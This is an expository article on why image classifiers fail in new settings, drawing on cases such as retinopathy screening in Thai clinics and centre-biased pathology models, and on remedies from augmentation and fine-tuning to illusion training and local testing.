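Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics who were using a Google system to detect it. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the visits took place over eight months. The system rejected photographs below a certain quality, which the clinics' conditions often produced.

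MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, many of which nurses had taken in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections caused further delays. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the share of rejected images at 8% to 39%.

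There is little sign of a learned bias here, although writers often describe this as a classifier that failed outside the laboratory. The designers had chosen the quality threshold, and a rejected photograph gets no diagnosis that could be biased. The diagnoses themselves were good. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. For retinopathy that threatened sight, the system was 94.7% accurate and caught 91.4% of cases, while the specialists who checked its work were 93.5% accurate and caught 84.8%.

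That study excluded patients whose eyes nurses couldn't photograph, so its accuracy figures don't account for every difficulty of screening. To find out whether the network was also biased on poor photographs, researchers would have to turn off the quality check and compare the network's answers with an expert's.

### Tissue, vines and camera traps

More recent medical cases concern pathology foundation models, large networks that learn from images of tissue and serve as the basis for cancer classifiers. Laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners, so a slide's appearance depends partly on where it came from. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 small images from five medical centres, covering five types of cancer. For each image, they found the 50 others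 with the most similar activations and calculated

$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple readout could identify the centre from its activations 99.3% of the time.

De Jong and colleagues then traced individual mistakes. Their classifier assigned each image the most common cancer type among its neighbours, so they could see which neighbours had caused an error. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of those neighbours would have come from the same centre as the misclassified image. For Phikon-v2, the share was over 95% among the closest neighbours.

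These errors depend on the centre, but de Jong and colleagues compared finished models without retraining any, so the models may have learned the bias in training, or it may come from their architecture. Even a network with random weights might group slides by colour.

*Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026), a vineyard study that included retraining, examines a detector that draws a box around each diseased area and names the disease. In the training images, boxes for mosaic virus disease typically covered 43.2% of the picture, so they contained a lot besides the symptoms. The paper then shows that the detector is unreliable on field photographs of other plant species, where every grape disease it reports is a false alarm.

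| Training data | False alarms for mosaic virus | All false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original boxes | 5,379 | 9,176 |
| Mosaic virus boxes shrunk to 10.8% of the picture | 1,805 | 5,971 |
| Mosaic virus removed from the classes | 0 | 7,056 |

Tighter boxes removed about a third of the false alarms, so labelling did affect how the detector handled unfamiliar images. But thousands of false alarms remained. When the researchers removed the class, the detector assigned many of the false alarms to other diseases instead, and those for botrytis rose from 3,537 to 5,350. The researchers concluded that loose boxes influence the shortcut but are not its underlying cause.

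Other cases outside medicine are less informative about causes. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, cite a network trained on more than 3 million camera-trap pictures from 18 American studies. It was about 97% accurate on data similar to its training data, but as little as 36% accurate on another collection from the same region. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) reports that patches of mostly background were enough to classify images better than chance in six of eight datasets. The background therefore offered a shortcut in those six, but a classifier that sees the whole plant may not use it.

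The evidence from consumer products is mostly anecdotal. Android Authority's *Gemini’s camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* describes one Australian user's complaints about Google's home cameras in May 2026. The cameras labelled cats as raccoons, although Australia has no wild raccoons and the user had set the location correctly. Too many American training images would explain this mistake, but nobody has tested that explanation.

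### Training on the right places

An obvious remedy is to collect images from the place where the classifier will work. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that adding GeoDE's photographs to ImageNet's helped. The main expense is finding and labelling the images, but Zech and colleagues' experiment shows that their composition matters too, because adding images from a hospital with an unusual rate of pneumonia gives the network a new shortcut.

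Developers can remove that shortcut by making the disease equally common in the images from each hospital. Deleting images to do this can waste a lot of data. Bringing Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate down to 5% would mean deleting about 13,000 of its 14,515 positive images. Developers could instead give those images less weight in training. With either method, the score on images from the training hospitals will probably fall, as it did from 0.899 to 0.739 in the engineered sets, because the network loses a shortcut that wouldn't have helped it at other hospitals.

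Taking positive and negative cases from similar sources isn't a complete solution either. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Valencia images, whose positive and negative cases came from the same region. They expected these networks to learn fewer shortcuts, but they too did well on images from their own dataset and poorly on the other dataset.

Article 10(4) of the EU's AI Act will require the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to take into account the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which each system is meant to work, as far as its purpose requires. In 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as some for hiring or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already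 fall under certain EU safety laws.

A developer could follow Article 10(4) and still train a biased network. A network intended for the two hospitals that supplied Zech and colleagues' X-rays, for example, would have had data from the right setting. Another part of Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for possible biases, which might reveal the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals. A company that sells a program for labelling buses and tractors probably has neither duty, unless the program has a safety function such as stopping a vehicle.

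### Altering images and penalising differences

If new images are too expensive, engineers can augment the ones they have. Random changes to the colours of tissue slides, for example, make the stain a less reliable sign of the laboratory. Augmentation also reduced texture bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, though it also lowered accuracy somewhat.

Augmentation works best when engineers know which cue to alter. Geirhos and colleagues' networks learned to handle one kind of noise but still failed on another.

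Pathologists also use the opposite approach, stain normalisation, which makes all slides look as if they came from one laboratory. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a test of 20 pathology models by Kömen and colleagues, who combined stain normalisation with a statistical correction to the models' activations. The models' accuracy still dropped from one medical centre to another.

Domain generalisation algorithms change the training penalty instead of the images. They take training data from several environments and typically minimise something like

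$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda D$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels. D measures how much the network's features differ between environments, and λ sets how much weight that difference gets. With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. A larger λ pushes the network towards features that look the same in every training hospital, in the hope that they will also look the same in a new one.

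In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many such algorithms with ordinary training on seven collections of datasets. They tuned all the methods with equal care, and ordinary training was hard to beat. Some of the gains in earlier papers may therefore have come from tuning the new algorithm more carefully than the baseline. Tuning is also difficult in practice, because the best λ is the one that works in the new place, and the developer has no images from there.

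The COVID-19 data show a more basic limit. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a popular group of methods, which make features independent of the source, can't be used when the source predicts the diagnosis perfectly, because they would also remove the signs of disease.

### Fine-tuning large models

Developers increasingly take a large model that has already learned from many environments and train it a little further, which is called fine-tuning. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026) fine-tuned ten pathology models to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. The average score rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on a later version of de Jong and colleagues' robustness index, where higher values again mean that biology matters more than the medical centre.

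To see how fine-tuning affected Phikon-v2, Filiot and colleagues automatically grouped its activations for images of breast-cancer patients' lymph nodes, without labels. Before fine-tuning, the groups partly matched the five medical centres and were unrelated to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, they matched the presence of cancer fairly well and the centres hardly at all. The improvement extended to unfamiliar centres, since none of the five had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

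Diagnostic performance improved less. The last column gives the average score on the 63 Patho-Bench tasks that Filiot and colleagues used, such as grading tumours and predicting survival.

| Model | Robustness index, before and after | Patho-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 54.1 → 55.8 |
| Phikon | 0.476 → 0.630 | 53.3 → 55.0 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 → 0.885 | 54.5 → 56.7 |
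| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.908 | 55.6 → 57.3 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.924 | 54.6 → 58.0 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 55.4 → 56.8 |

All ten models improved on Patho-Bench. The authors report no overall trade-off, but there were small losses on individual tests. For example, H0-mini did slightly worse on a set of tasks with small image tiles.

Phikon-v2, Phikon and UNI2-h each gained 1.7 points on Patho-Bench, although the robustness index rose more than twice as much for Phikon-v2 as for the other two. A large reduction in measured bias therefore doesn't guarantee a large improvement in diagnosis. However, Patho-Bench measures general performance, and the benefit might be greater at a hospital with an unusual scanner.

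This result is the most promising among these remedies because it covers ten models and includes centres not used in fine-tuning. The next step would be to count wrong diagnoses at new hospitals before and after fine-tuning.

### Refusing unfamiliar images

A system can also withhold its answer when an image looks too poor or too unfamiliar. It scores each image and passes any that fall below a threshold to a person. Raising the threshold usually prevents more errors but creates more work. In the Thai clinics, where the reported rejection rates ranged from 8% to 39%, one extra appointment for every rejected image would have meant 80 to 390 extra appointments per 1,000 images.

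When the cause of a failure is known, it can be easy to make a program refuse the images it would fail on. The Mayo Clinic runs 17 of its own image-processing programs, which Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe in *State of the AI*. One outlines arteries in CT scans and often crashed on images from a new type of scanner. The team traced the crashes to images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or with slices thinner than half a millimetre, both of which the new scanners often produced.

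This was a technical fault rather than a learned bias, since the program produced no outline at all. The team stopped sending it such images while they developed a new version. Specialists then outlined those arteries from scratch, which took a median of 44 minutes, compared with 19 minutes when they had the program's outline to correct. This was still better than waiting for the program, which often ran for more than an hour before failing.

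Images that look normal but lead to a wrong answer are harder to refuse. A system that checks for blur or strange colours would accept an X-ray with a misleading side marker, for example. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray cite a study of six medical datasets in which better performance on out-of-distribution tests did not make models better at detecting their own mistakes on familiar kinds of image, so developers need to test the two abilities separately.

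### Adding illusions to the training images

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Geometric Visual Illusions as Perceptual Inductive Biases for Vision Models*, tried a more unusual remedy, which was to add geometric illusions to the training images. They took a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer already trained on a large version of ImageNet and trained them further on 100 of its classes, along with drawings of illusions, including the Müller-Lyer and Poggendorff figures, and matching drawings without the inducers, the parts that cause the illusion. The networks were trained to detect which drawings contained an illusion. They were not trained to judge lengths, so this training didn't teach them to make the error people make when they see these illusions.

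The team tried three ways of adding the task and trained each network ten times.

| Extra task | ResNet-50 accuracy | Transformer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.11% | 87.24% |
| Illusion labels in the same list as the objects | 85.14% | 87.43% |
| A separate output for illusions | 85.05% | 87.42% |
| A separate output, plus "illusion" as an extra object class | 85.13% | 87.59% |

The largest gain was 0.35 percentage points, or about 18 pictures if the test set had the usual 50 per class. That is roughly three times its standard error, so the gain may well be real, though it is the largest of six comparisons. ResNet-50 gained essentially nothing.

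Even if the transformer's gain is real, the experiment doesn't show that illusions caused it. Any extra task with clean line drawings, such as telling circles from squares, might have helped, and Yang and colleagues didn't include such a control. When they retrained the networks with nine different strengths of illusion, accuracy on ImageNet pictures stayed about the same. If the illusions had caused the gain, their strength should probably have mattered.

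The extra task can also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide, the third method lowered one network's accuracy from 61.2% to 51.4% and ResNet-50's from 54.9% to 48.1%. Yang and colleagues think the drawings were too coarse at that size for the networks to learn from. They tested accuracy only on the kinds of pictures used in training, so they provide no evidence that illusions help a classifier in a new environment.

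### What an illusion test could add

Before using a classifier, people should test it on labelled images from the place where they intend to use it, as O'Shea-Wheller and Murray argue. For the farmers, 400 photographs would be enough to estimate an accuracy of around 80% to within about 4 percentage points. The photographs would have to show different scenes, since 400 frames of the same tractor would be little help in estimating the classifier's accuracy on other tractors.

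Such tests are still rare in some fields. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reviews 30 studies of networks that sort images of rubbish. None of the studies trained a network on one dataset and tested it on another from a different region, and none kept the physical objects in the test images out of the training images. A network could therefore have been tested on the same bottle it was trained on.

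Controlled tests can help explain why a classifier makes mistakes. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection* (2025) reports a test on a physical model of a patient with three aneurysms (bulges in arteries of the brain). Researchers scanned the model at different radiation doses and reconstructed the images with different methods. A commercial detector found one aneurysm in 92.9% of scans, another in 74.6% and the third in only 2.4%. Specialists could see all three at every dose above a low minimum. The researchers suspect that the third type was rare in the detector's training data, but the maker hasn't disclosed the data.

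Illusion figures offer the same kind of control and are most relevant to systems that take measurements. If a program measures the length of a tumour, a tester could place the same tumour in images of different surrounding tissue and check whether the measurement changes.

There is no good reason yet to treat a strong illusion as a warning of errors in practical use. Ward, Zhang, and Biscione and colleagues measured illusions in networks but did not compare them with such errors. Even a bias that directly affects the labels can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyses a simple classifier that has learned a shortcut. With the same training data, the classifier fails in a setting where the shortcut's correlation with the label is −0.30 but not in one where it is 0.70. If the two classes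 are equally common, the shortcut alone would give the right answer 35% of the time in the first setting and 85% in the second.

Researchers could look for a link between the illusion and effective robustness, which adjusts for accuracy on images like those used in training, by measuring both in many networks. Detecting a moderate correlation of 0.4 with 80% probability would take about 47 networks. The networks would have to differ in design or training data, because differences among 47 near-copies of VGG-19 would mostly reflect their random starting weights.
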